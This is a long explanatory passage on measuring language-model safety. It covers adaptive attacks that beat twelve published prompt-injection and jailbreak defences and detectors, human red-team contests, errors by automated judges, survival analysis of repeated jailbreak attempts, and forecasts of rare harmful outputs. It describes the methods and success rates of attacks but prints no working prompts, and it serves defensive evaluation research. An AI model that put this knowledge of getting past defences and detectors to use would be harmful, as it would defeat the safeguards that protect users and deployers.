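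One can convert such a score into an expected time by assuming that it stays constant. A flaw with a 10% chance of exploitation every 30 days has a hazard of −ln(0.9)/30, or about 0.0035 per day, and an expected time to exploitation of about 285 days. The owner of a system has to consider all its flaws together. With 100 independent unpatched flaws at 1% each, the chance that attackers use at least one within 30 days is 63%. Scores change from day to day, for instance when someone publishes exploit code, so the 285-day estimate would soon be out of date.

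Project Glasswing was an unusual test of these forecasts. The average score of the firms' flaws did not change detectably after the launch, so if the scores were right, attacks should have risen along with disclosures. Mosk found no such rise. The forecasts may have been too high for flaws found by AI, since attackers had mostly not discovered these, unlike the flaws of earlier years. Too few flaws were exploited to be sure, and early scores depend heavily on how dangerous a flaw looks.

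### Why forecasts are possible for software flaws

Forecasters have many past cases to learn from. Mosk counts 176,384 catalogued flaws published in less than three years, and his two catalogues of exploitation cover 5,718 flaws in total. If 1% of flaws were exploited, a forecaster would expect to find only one exploited flaw among 100 but a thousand among 100,000, enough to compare different kinds of flaw and different vendors.

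The records also share identifiers. Each publicly catalogued flaw receives a Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) number, which vendors, researchers and government agencies all use. When a company publishes a flaw, a researcher posts exploit code for it and a security firm detects an attack, a reader can match the three reports by CVE number without having to read each one and judge whether they concern the same flaw.

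Finally, forecasters need a way to detect real attacks so they can learn which predictions came true. Antivirus programs on millions of computers report what they detect, and security firms and government agencies investigate intrusions. Coverage is uneven, as the late evidence for Chinese routers shows, but these sources don't depend on attackers announcing their success.

EPSS can score only catalogued flaws, so it gives no probability for the undiscovered flaws in a newly released program. The closest guide to those is the record of earlier releases, where the time to the first known vulnerability ranged from one day to more than three years.

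## Published defences retested by attackers who adapt

Developers of defences for language models mostly lack the records of real attacks that forecasters of software flaws use to check their predictions, so they report how a defence performs against a fixed set of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

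### The twelve defences

Three of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the text that the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any outside material, and RPO adds an instruction that its developers optimised against earlier attacks. The researchers tried the first two on AgentDojo, a test in which a model does office tasks while reading material that may contain prompt injections. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. RPO targets jailbreaks, and two adaptive attacks on it succeeded 96% and 98% of the time.

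Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, but adaptive attacks raised it to 96%. Adaptive attacks succeeded against Circuit Breakers and StruQ in every case the researchers tried.

Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are detectors, separate programs that screen text for attacks. Adaptive attacks succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard and more than 90% of the time against the other three.

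Data Sentinel and MELON each rely on a check that attackers aren't supposed to know about. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but the adaptive attack got past it every time. Against MELON, an attacker who knew nothing about the defence succeeded 76% of the time on one model, and an attacker who knew exactly how it worked succeeded 95% of the time.

### People against the same defences

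The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants tried to take over models with prompt injections without being told which defences were in place. They made 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON.

People and an automated search both attempted 29 of the scenarios, each pairing a defence with a particular model. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. A developer who hires one excellent tester may therefore miss weaknesses that a larger group would find.

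Most attempts failed. For example, only 1.1% of submissions succeeded when MELON protected one version of GPT-5. But a low success rate per attempt gives little protection when hundreds of people are trying.

The rate per submission is also a poor measure of the defence. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard in place and 9.3% without it, but the detector probably didn't make the model easier to attack. The prizes rewarded shorter attacks, so people who had already succeeded had a reason to keep submitting new versions, which probably raised the rate in some challenges.

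### How many queries the defences cost an attacker

The automated search could send up to 800 queries per scenario, though it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. (The method used on the jailbreak defences ran 32 sessions of five attempts each for every target.) Nasr and colleagues also recorded how many queries the search needed before its first success, which is a time to first success measured in attempts. These are their results for Gemini 2.5 Pro:

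| Defence | Success rate of the fixed attack | Success rate of the search | Median queries to first success | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
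| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

On this model, an attacker needs one extra query to get past Spotlighting. PIGuard more than triples the number of queries needed, but the model then completes only about half as many of its users' tasks. MELON and PIGuard both have a perfect score against the fixed attack, but the search broke one of them considerably more often than the other, and in less than half as many queries.

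The medians leave out every scenario the search failed to break, so they are too low for the stronger combinations. With Spotlighting protecting GPT-5 Mini, for instance, the median was 73.5 queries, but the search broke only 47% of scenarios. Including the failures as censored observations raises the median to more than 800.

Some of the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks comes from the number of tries. The fixed attack was a single template, while the search could make hundreds of attempts, and Chouldechova and her co-authors warned against comparing success rates from such different numbers of attempts. But real attackers can also try again, so a test without retries will underestimate the danger.

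The number of tries also matters because attackers improve. The automated attacker did badly against Data Sentinel at first, then found a few partial successes and quickly refined them. Its chance of success on each try was rising, so a tester who had stopped early would have concluded that the defence was strong.

### Limits of the retest

The researchers tested whether each defence could withstand a determined attacker, not how long it would last. They set no tight limit on computing power, and argued that a defence isn't secure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours. This is a reasonable standard for claims of robustness, but an owner who can detect and block an attacker within an hour would still want to know whether an attack takes ten minutes or a day.

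The automated attackers also had advantages that a member of the public may lack, such as seeing how confident a detector was that each text was an attack. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack method they thought most likely to work. They left out defences that make the model plan all its actions before it reads any outside material, because planted instructions can't change the plan and would fail in most of the scenarios. Such defences suit only some tasks. All twelve defences tested failed, but this doesn't show that every possible defence would.

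### Why the original scores were so low

A fixed test contains attacks found earlier, usually against older models. Most safety benchmarks work this way, according to Jain, Hartmann and Li in *Adaptive Adversaries*. Once the attacks are public, developers can train their models on them or on similar examples. The score then improves whether or not the model has become harder to attack in other ways.

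MetaSecAlign is a version of Meta's Llama-3.3 70B with extra training against standard prompt injections. The training reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attack from 35% to 5%, but that of the adaptive search only from 100% to 96%. The search's median number of queries rose from 14 to 37, so the training made attacks take more work, but by much less than the sevenfold drop in the fixed attack's success rate suggests.

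Suppose there are 1,000 ways to word a forbidden request and 58 of them work. A public test includes 20 of the wordings, of which 8 work, so the attack success rate is 40%. The developer then trains the model to refuse those 8, and the rate on the test drops to 0%. If an attacker tries all 1,000 wordings in random order, the first success takes about 17 attempts on average before the training and about 20 after it.

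*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested for this problem in ten guardrails, which are models that screen text for harmful content. One guardrail performed 57.2 percentage points worse on new prompts than on public benchmark prompts. The researchers suggested that its developers had fitted it to the public prompts, or that those prompts had got into its training data. Another guardrail, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, had a gap of only 6.5 points, and the researchers thought it might be the better choice against new attacks despite its lower overall accuracy.

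The score is also an average over all the attacks in the test, whereas an attacker will look for the one that works best. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that fixed templates produced 80 confirmed jailbreaks of Claude Opus 4.8 in roughly 50,000 attempts (0.17%) and 17 of Claude Fable 5 in about the same number (0.04%). The strongest adaptive method succeeded in 8.52% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 5.02% against Fable 5, about 50 and 125 times the template rates. These rates are per attempt, so they can't be compared directly with the share of scenarios that Nasr and his co-authors broke.

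Finally, the attacks in a fixed test do not improve as attackers' tools do. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) used language models as attackers in more than 600 pairings of attacker and target. The attackers' average success rates had a correlation above 0.84 with their scores on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. More capable targets were harder to break. A model in use for two years will therefore face stronger attackers at the end than at the beginning.

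### The case against using scans as a benchmark

Some developers of testing tools oppose using the results as scores. The program garak (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024) sends a model up to thousands of attack prompts and automatically checks the replies. Its developers wrote that it would be "pointless" to treat the results as a benchmark. Users can choose different attacks for each run, so two results may not be comparable. More importantly, whether a reply is a security failure depends on what the model is for. A violent passage may be a failure in a children's tutor but acceptable in a tool for crime novelists.

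Derczynski and colleagues also argued that any fixed set of prompts becomes less useful with age. As developers fix the problems in the set, less of it represents what attackers do, so scores can keep rising while becoming less relevant. In their view, the purpose of a scan is to discover weaknesses that a person can investigate. A scan can help the owner decide how to use the model, but it can't list every weakness.

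### Errors in judging success

Scanners usually use a program that looks for particular phrases, or another language model, to decide whether an attack worked. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, ran 25 of garak's attack categories against three models and collected about 23,000 replies. They labelled each reply twice, once with garak's own judges, which mostly follow fixed rules, and once with a language model. The two labels differed for more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and for more than half in six. In a category that tests whether a model will make false claims, they differed for 97%.

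Erez and colleagues used a second language model as the reference for the 22 disputed categories. Garak's judges agreed with it 72% of the time and the first language model did so 89% of the time, although garak's judges agreed with it more often in four categories. The researchers estimated that reported success rates could be off by as much as 33 percentage points in either direction. One of them also labelled 200 replies by hand and agreed with the reference model on 93%. Of the 14 disagreements, 10 were replies that the model had wrongly counted as successful attacks.

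False positives are particularly harmful when measuring the time to first success, because one mistake ends the trial. If a judge wrongly reports success for 1% of harmless replies, a model that nobody can break will appear to fail after 100 attempts on average, and has a 63% chance of appearing to fail within the first 100. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, raised this problem for attacks that make many attempts, and recommended checking their successes by hand.

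Their paper lists many other sources of error. Common jailbreak datasets contain only 100 to 500 prompts. If 75 of 150 prompts succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 42% to 58%, and this holds only if future prompts resemble those in the test. Small technical choices also change the measured success rate. The same attack on the same model succeeded 71% to 85% of the time under several reasonable set-ups, but 47% of the time when the researchers removed the standing instructions that normally precede a conversation.

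Beyer and colleagues also pointed out that testers usually take a model's most likely reply, whereas public chatbots choose their words with some randomness. A model that refuses a request in testing may therefore answer it on the tenth try in public use. The researchers compared two popular judges on more than five million replies and found biases of up to 25% for particular attacks and 24% between models.

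These errors can change rankings as well as scores. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, a change in the evaluation procedure moved one family of attacks from the top of a ranking to the bottom. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found that judges of small language models gave more ambiguous verdicts when prompts were complex or replies were badly written, which makes rankings by average score fragile. A weak model that rambles may be hard to tell from a careful one.

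Judging errors probably don't explain the AgentDojo results. An attack in that test succeeds if the model carries out the attacker's task, such as sending an email, and the software checks this directly. Nasr and his co-authors also verified their attacks by hand. But the automatic check sometimes failed in the contest, and human judges had to settle appeals.

### What fixed tests are good for

A fixed test takes little effort to run and is repeatable, so it is a good way to notice when an update has broken something. If a new version of a model fails 20% of a set of old attacks and the previous version failed 1%, the developer should find out why before releasing it, because old attacks are public and anyone can copy them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety testing, likewise notes that a benchmark can help detect the effect of a change even if it is unsuitable as a general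 measure.

Nasr and his co-authors concluded that detectors can still block unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. If most attackers copy an attack from a website and give up when it fails, a low success rate for published attacks is a fairly good estimate of how often they will succeed. But the first successful attack is likely to come from someone more persistent.

Beyer and his co-authors gave several arguments for small datasets, despite their criticisms. Strong attacks can require hundreds of thousands of queries per prompt, so larger datasets would exclude many university researchers. Fifty prompts were enough to show that adaptive attacks could reach very high success rates, because the effect was so large. They also noted that other areas of machine learning had made progress with flawed measures.

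Fixed tests sometimes can rank systems that differ greatly. Nasr and his co-authors reported success rates for fixed and adaptive attacks on 32 combinations of a model and a defence (or no defence). Wherever the fixed attack succeeded at least 15% of the time, the adaptive search succeeded at least 82% of the time. Across all 32, the two success rates have a rank correlation of about 0.75, where 1 means the rankings are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 means they are unrelated.

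The fixed attack's low success rates, which a developer would most like to rely on, were the least informative. The fixed attack never succeeded against 12 of the combinations, but the search broke between 47% and 89% of the scenarios for each. Two other combinations had a fixed-attack success rate of 1%, and the search reached 61% on one and 99% on the other. The correlation is also weaker evidence because the combinations involve only four models, two of which are versions of the same one.

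Ranking two models by safety doesn't show how much harm either will do. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that failure rates mainly support relative rankings unless testers weight them by how often each kind of request occurs in use. A 1% failure rate on a request leads to far more failures if a million people make that request than if a hundred do. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) proposes a way to compare models when no suitable benchmark is available, as with Norwegian public services, but cautions that the method doesn't prove a score reflects safety in use.

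### A test of predictive validity

A test has predictive validity if its scores forecast later results. Reliability only requires the test to give similar scores when repeated. A jailbreak test that always reports a 0% attack success rate because its attacks are out of date is reliable, but it doesn't predict how well a model will resist current attacks.

To find out whether a fixed test predicts attacks after release, researchers would have to record each model's score before release, so that nobody could adjust the test after seeing the results. They would also have to define a successful attack in advance and record when each model first suffered one. Models that nobody had broken by the end of the study would count as censored observations. The researchers could then calculate the rank correlation between the scores and the times to first successful attack. They would need to allow for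 exposure, because a popular model may be broken sooner than a weaker one that few people attack.

The study would need many models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared two safety benchmarks and found a rank correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which suggested that models good at one were bad at the other. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of random selections of seven from the 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

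No published study of many models appears to have compared scores fixed before release with the attacks that followed. Wang and colleagues came fairly close by checking whether benchmark scores agree with other measures of behaviour. Three benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. Llama-3.1-8B came first at avoiding harmful tasks, second to last at resisting prompt injection, and last at recognising harmless records of AI activity as harmless.

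The scores for avoiding harmful tasks did agree with a separate jailbreak test. After the researchers adjusted for the models' general knowledge, the rank correlation across 19 models was 0.72, with a wide interval of 0.17 to 0.97. Some agreement is to be expected, because both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests. Both also used prepared prompts, and the researchers describe their outside measures as stand-ins for real-world harm.

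## Counting attempts until a language model first gives way

Two models can have the same attack success rate even though one usually fails on the first attempt and the other on the tenth. Some researchers therefore record how many attempts an attacker needs and apply survival analysis to the counts. Meyers and colleagues had already used survival models for image classifiers.

### Sixty requests, ten attempts each

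In *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, Topol (2026) tested three models small enough to run on a laptop: Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. He took 60 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, 20 each on misinformation, illegal activities and general harm. He sent each request to each model up to ten times in the same words, stopping when the model complied. A model that refuses at first may comply later because its replies are partly random.

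A larger language model sorted the replies into five levels. Topol counted the top two levels as jailbreaks. These were full compliance and replies in which the model refused the final goal but gave the steps needed to reach it. Within ten attempts, 31 of the 60 requests succeeded against Phi-3 Mini, six against Llama 3.2 and four against Qwen3.

The standard way to turn such results into a survival function is the Kaplan-Meier estimate:

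Ŝ(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) · (1 − d₂/n₂) · … · (1 − dₜ/nₜ)

Here nᵢ is the number of requests that have not succeeded before attempt i and that the tester is still trying, and dᵢ is the number that succeed at attempt i. Each factor is the share of these nᵢ requests that the model resists at attempt i. The factors are multiplied because a request survives only if it fails at every attempt.

Against Phi-3 Mini, 26 of the 60 requests succeeded in the first five attempts, which left 34. Another five succeeded in the next five attempts. Taking five attempts at a time, the estimate is

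Ŝ(5) = 1 − 26/60 = 0.57

Ŝ(10) = (1 − 26/60) · (1 − 5/34) = 0.48.

The second figure is 29/60, the share of requests that never succeeded. Topol gave every request the same limit of ten attempts, so a plain count would have produced the same curve.

The Kaplan-Meier estimate is useful when tests end at different points. Suppose a tester tries ten requests, one of which succeeds at attempt 2. The tester abandons five others after attempt 3 because the budget is short, and one of the remaining four succeeds at attempt 6. The estimated probability that the model survives six attempts is (1 − 1/10) · (1 − 1/4) = 0.675. Treating the five abandoned requests as if they had failed on all six attempts gives 0.8, which is too high. Leaving them out gives 0.6 but ignores the three failed attempts at each.

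The method assumes that the abandoned requests would have done about as well as the ones that continued. If the tester dropped the five that looked least promising, the estimate exaggerates how easily the model gives way.

Topol compared the models with the log-rank test, which checks whether attacks on one model succeed earlier or more often than they would if both models had the same survival curve. Phi-3 Mini was clearly weaker than the other two (p < 0.0001 in both cases). The test did not distinguish Llama 3.2 from Qwen3 (p = 0.48), which is unsurprising with only ten successful attacks on the two combined.

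Topol also made nine comparisons within the three categories. In general harm, Qwen3 did better than Llama 3.2 with a p-value of 0.037, but such a result can easily occur by chance in nine comparisons. He calls Qwen3 completely resistant in this category because none of the 20 requests succeeded, but that result would also be plausible if as many as 14% of such requests could succeed within ten attempts.

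Errors by the judge are a larger problem for the two stronger models. Topol compared the judging model's labels with human labels on 749 other replies and found that they differed on 17.1%. Even a judge that misclassified only 1% of refusals as jailbreaks would produce about six false jailbreaks across 60 requests with ten attempts each, which is as many jailbreaks as Llama 3.2 had in total.

### Medians that leave out the failures

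Topol's table gives Phi-3 Mini a median time to jailbreak of two attempts. But the survival estimate after five attempts is 0.57, so fewer than half of the requests had succeeded by then, and the median must come later. The published medians appear to cover only the requests that succeeded. In the following table, the number of successes and the last column are calculated from his survival estimates and success rates:

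| Model and requests | Requests that succeeded | Published median | Survival after 5 attempts | Survival after 10 attempts | Median with failures included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini, all | 31 of 60 | 2 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 6 to 10 |
| Llama 3.2, all | 6 of 60 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.90 | more than 10 |
| Qwen3, all | 4 of 60 | 6 | 0.97 | 0.93 | more than 10 |
| Phi-3 Mini, misinformation | 16 of 20 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1 to 5 |
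| Llama 3.2, misinformation | 1 of 20 | 7 | 1.00 | 0.95 | more than 10 |
| Qwen3, misinformation | 3 of 20 | 8 | 0.95 | 0.85 | more than 10 |

Phi-3 Mini and Llama 3.2 have the same published median, although five times as many requests succeeded against Phi-3 Mini. Llama 3.2's median of seven attempts for misinformation comes from a single success. According to a note under the original table, a dash marks cases where more than half of the requests never succeeded. Under that rule, every row for Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 should have a dash, but only one does.

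The survival curves and log-rank tests don't have this flaw, because they include the failed attacks, so the conclusion that Phi-3 Mini is by far the weakest of the three still holds. But nine in ten requests never worked on Llama 3.2, and a developer who read only the medians would think it usually gives way on the second attempt.

*Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) studied an online game in which people try to make a language model reveal a secret password. Players adjust their attacks to the model's replies and must enter the right password to move on, so the game checks success automatically. In October and November 2024, the researchers ran a version that randomly assigned players to one of three OpenAI models and one of three uses: a general chatbot, a program that summarises texts, and a chatbot restricted to one topic. They collected almost 280,000 prompts from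 more than 15,000 players.

One of their measures, attacks per exploit, is the average number of attacks that a successful player sent:

attacks per exploit = (attacks sent by successful players) / (number of successful players).

Suppose one player succeeds after five attacks and nine others give up after 20 attacks each. The paper's formula gives 5 because it leaves out the players who failed. The paper's text instead describes dividing the total number of attacks by the number of exploits, which gives 185.

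The omission makes strong defences look weaker than they are. In the restricted chatbot running on GPT-4, a simple word filter stopped 44% of attackers, and the successful ones needed 10.1 attacks on average. A combination of defences stopped 88%, and the successful ones needed 14.7. The combination was only about one and a half times as strong when measured by attacks per exploit, but almost five times as strong when measured by the share of attackers who got through, which fell from 56% to 12%.

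The measure is also erratic when few players succeed. In the summarising program on GPT-4o-mini, successful players needed 9.8 attacks to get past a short instruction to ignore commands in the text, but only 2.0 to get past the combined defences. The two set-ups stopped nearly the same share of attackers (81% and 83%), and the 2.0 probably comes from very few people. In the general chatbot on the same model, nobody beat the combined defences, so the study's best result has no score.

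### Summaries that include the failures

Pfister and colleagues mainly measure security by the attacker failure rate, which is the share of sessions that fail. A session is one player's attempts at one level of the game. The rate includes everyone who tried, and it has a value even when no one succeeds. But it doesn't show how much effort the successful attackers needed, and it depends on how persistent the players were. Between 10% and 17% of sessions failed at the first level, where the model had no instruction to keep the password secret. According to the researchers, these players had not understood the game or had lost interest.

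For the same reason, a Kaplan-Meier curve of the players' attacks would be hard to interpret. Players who are stuck are more likely to quit than players who are making progress, so those who remain after 50 attacks are probably better than average. Their success rate is a poor guide to what the others would have achieved if they had continued.

A restricted mean avoids this problem by giving every trial the same limit. The sum that Talokar and colleagues use is a measure of this kind. For a limit of K attack strategies, it is

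RMJD(K) = P(T ≤ 1) + P(T ≤ 2) + … + P(T ≤ K),

where RMJD stands for restricted mean jailbreak discovery and T is the number of the first strategy that works. With a limit of ten, a scenario that falls to the first strategy contributes 10 to the average, one that falls to the tenth contributes 1, and one that never falls contributes 0. Suppose that two models each fail in four scenarios out of ten. If the first model always fails at the first strategy and the second always at the eighth, their scores are 4.0 and 1.2.

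The team tested five models on 176 harmful tasks that involved software tools. An automated attacker could try up to ten strategies per task, with up to ten conversation turns per strategy. Qwen3-Next gave way most readily, followed by DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. This order was the same however many strategies the attacker had tried, so the new measure ranked the models as a success rate would have. The choice of measure would matter more for two models whose success-rate curves cross, because their ranking by success rate would depend on how many strategies the attacker was allowed.

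Recording the time of each jailbreak also lets researchers estimate how a single factor changes the hazard. Talokar and colleagues used a Cox model, which compares hazards between conditions within the same task, so that differences in task difficulty cancel out. Against Gemini 3 Flash, a strategy in Urdu had between 1.18 and 2.08 times the hazard of one in English (a 95% confidence interval). Against Qwen3-Next, a strategy in Telugu had 0.44 to 0.74 times the hazard of one in English. GPT-5.1 showed no clear differences between languages. In Telugu, Qwen3-Next still used the harmful tools but often too badly for the result to count as a jailbreak, so the lower hazard doesn't mean that the model was more careful in that language.

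A restricted mean depends on its limit. If the limit is ten strategies, a model that would have failed at the eleventh gets the same score as one that would never have failed. Scores with a limit of ten also can't be compared with scores with a limit of five.

Another approach is to measure effort in money. In *When Success Rates Mislead*, Irregular, a company that tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, recommends reporting the expected cost per success:

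expected cost per success = (cost of all runs) / (number of successful runs).

The expected cost per success is the average cost of a run divided by the success rate. It is the dollar equivalent of the constant-hazard estimate of expected time, which divides total testing time by the number of successes. Irregular reports results for one advanced model on two tasks. On a task involving a misused encryption scheme, the model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at an average of $3.81 per run, or $224 per success. On a task that required moving through a network, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at an average of $40.18 per run, or $965 per success. The second task has a higher success rate, but each success costs an attacker more than four times as much.

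The successful runs alone cost an average of $2.87 on the first task and $7.15 on the second. These figures have the same bias as attacks per exploit. Someone who budgeted $7.15 for the network task would need about 135 times that amount.

Successful runs are cheap because they end when the model reaches its goal, whereas failed runs continue to the step limit. An attacker could therefore save money by stopping runs sooner. If no successful run on the network task had cost more than $10, stopping every run at $10 would have kept the expected cost below about $240. The published $965 is partly a result of the testers' limit of 1,000 steps per run.

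If no attempt succeeds, the formula gives no estimate, and Irregular recommends stating how much the testers spent before they stopped. If the hazard is constant, that amount also gives a lower bound on the expected cost. At 95% confidence, the bound is about $3,300 if testers spend $10,000 without a success, and about 67 cents if they stop after $2.

These tasks involve models attacking computer systems, but the formula applies equally to people attacking models. Irregular notes that cost matters most when attackers can retry without consequences and don't care which of many targets they hit. It matters less when a failed attempt alerts the defender, as happens when a developer blocks accounts after suspicious requests. In a simulation based on the password game, Pfister and colleagues ended each session after three flagged attacks. This stopped 75% of the successful sessions whose final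 attack had got past all the separate defences. Under such a limit, the average number of attacks needed matters less than the chance of succeeding in the first few, at least until the attacker opens a new account.

### Easy and hard requests

Topol found that the hazard for Phi-3 Mini, meaning the chance that a request that had not yet succeeded would succeed on the next attempt, fell with repeated attempts. Based on his survival estimates, it was about 11% per attempt over the first five attempts and about 3% over the last five. He interpreted the early attempts as a critical window in which the model's safeguards weaken, and suggested monitoring the conversation more closely or resetting it during that period.

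However, the experiment appears to have started a new conversation for each attempt. If so, earlier attempts couldn't have weakened or strengthened the model, because it had no memory of them. The hazard can still fall because some requests are easier than others.

Suppose half of all requests succeed with probability 0.1 per attempt and the other half with probability 0.0001. A tester picks one at random and repeats it until it works. The survival function is

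S(t) = 0.5 · 0.9ᵗ + 0.5 · 0.9999ᵗ.

The median is about 50 attempts. By then, nearly all of the easy requests have succeeded, but hardly any of the hard ones have. The mean is 5,005 attempts, the average of 10 for easy requests and 10,000 for hard ones, which is about a hundred times the median.

Each failure makes it more likely that the tester has picked a hard request:

| Failed attempts so far | Chance that the request is an easy one | Chance that the next attempt succeeds |
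|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 26% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 11% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.06% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.01% |

The hazard falls by a factor of almost 500 over the first 100 attempts because easy requests tend to succeed early, leaving the harder ones. The probability for each request stays constant, so a developer who saw successful attacks become rarer might wrongly conclude that the safeguards were improving.

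A model with a high attack success rate and a rapidly falling hazard, such as Phi-3 Mini, does worst in the first few attempts. After five attempts, 43% of requests had succeeded against Phi-3 Mini, compared with 3% against Qwen3. This also casts doubt on Topol's suggestion that such a model may suit brief, monitored interactions.

The number of attempts an attacker needs depends on whether they insist on one particular request. An attacker who picks a new request at random after every failure has about a 5% chance each time and succeeds after 20 attempts on average, while one who wants the answer to a particular hard request needs 10,000 on average. Anyone estimating the time to first success for a deployed model therefore has to specify whether any prohibited answer counts or only certain dangerous ones.

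A limited test also gives a poor estimate of the mean. If the tester gives up on each request after 1,000 attempts, nearly all of the easy requests will have succeeded, but only about 10% of the hard ones. The successful requests take about 52 attempts on average. Dividing the total number of attempts by the number of successes gives about 880, which is closer but still less than a fifth of the true mean, because this method assumes a constant hazard. A better estimate requires either a longer test or an assumption about the hard requests.

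The mean is infinite if even a few requests never succeed, because S(t) then never drops below their share. The median may still exist. If 49% of requests can never succeed and the rest succeed with probability 0.1 per attempt, the median is 38 attempts. If exactly half can never succeed, there is no median either. For a test with a fixed limit, publishing the survival curve up to that limit is safer than reducing it to a mean.

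### Forecasting rare failures

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, by Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, is the most direct attempt to use a small test to predict failures after release. Its starting point is that developers test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while users may send billions. Suppose that one query in 10,000 always produces a harmful answer and the others never do. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of including no harmful queries, but a deployment with 100,000 queries is almost certain to include at least one.

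When a query fails once, the model may have had a 1% chance of answering it or a one-in-a-billion chance. Jones and colleagues call this chance the query's elicitation probability. One way to measure it is to send the same query many times and count the harmful replies. Another way, which takes less computation, is to choose one harmful reply and calculate the probability that the model would produce it word for word.

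The forecast uses only the most dangerous queries in the test. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. In a test of 1,000 queries, Q(1,000) is roughly the highest value observed. The researchers assume that, for large n,

−log Q(n) = C · n⁻ᶜ,

where C and c are positive constants. They estimate these constants by fitting a straight line, on suitable logarithmic scales, to the ten highest probabilities in the test. They then extend the line to larger n. The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The theory shows that under fairly general conditions the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes, and the researchers assume one of them, the Gumbel distribution.

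For example, suppose Q(100) is 10⁻⁸ and Q(1,000) is 10⁻⁴, so making n ten times larger halves the exponent. If the pattern continues, Q(10,000) is 10⁻² and Q(100,000) is 10⁻¹. Sending each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly produce no harmful replies, but 100,000 queries of the same kind can be expected to include one that works about once in ten tries.

The researchers tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers made forecasts based on 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared the forecasts with the results for 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for two Claude models and for the versions of both from before safety training.

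The new method's forecast of the highest elicitation probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when predicting from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fits a standard curve to all the queries instead of only the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

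These probabilities were for one exact reply, and most were tiny. The researchers therefore ran a smaller test that was closer to real use. They sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a key piece of information. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the larger set would contain a query that worked more than half the time.

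One of the quantities they forecast is directly related to the time to first success. If users send n queries once each, and query i has elicitation probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one harmful reply is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

The chance that a model gives way at least once is one minus the survival function, with time measured in queries. The researchers used a test of 1,000 queries to forecast this chance for deployments of up to 500,000 queries. Their forecasts had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 20. The chance could be high even when no single query was likely to work, because many small probabilities add up.

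A developer who knew how often users send such queries could convert the forecast into days. If the chance of at least one harmful reply reaches 50% at 200,000 queries, and users send 2,000 such queries a day, the median time to the first harmful reply is 100 days. An error of up to a factor of 20 in the number of queries could put that median anywhere between five days and five and a half years.

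The forecasts assume that queries after release come from the same distribution as those in the test. This was true in the experiments because the researchers drew both sets from the same pool. Each pool came from one language model following one set of instructions, and the simulated attackers did not adapt. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may adjust their queries to the model, but they did not test the forecasts under those conditions. If an attacker invents a method absent from the test, the ten most dangerous queries in the test reveal little about it. The adaptive attacks on published defences succeeded with such methods.

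The largest deployments in the study had at most a thousand times as many queries as the test. Predicting from 1,000 queries to a billion means extending the line by a factor of a million. The researchers expect this to work, but checking it would require generating millions or billions of queries.

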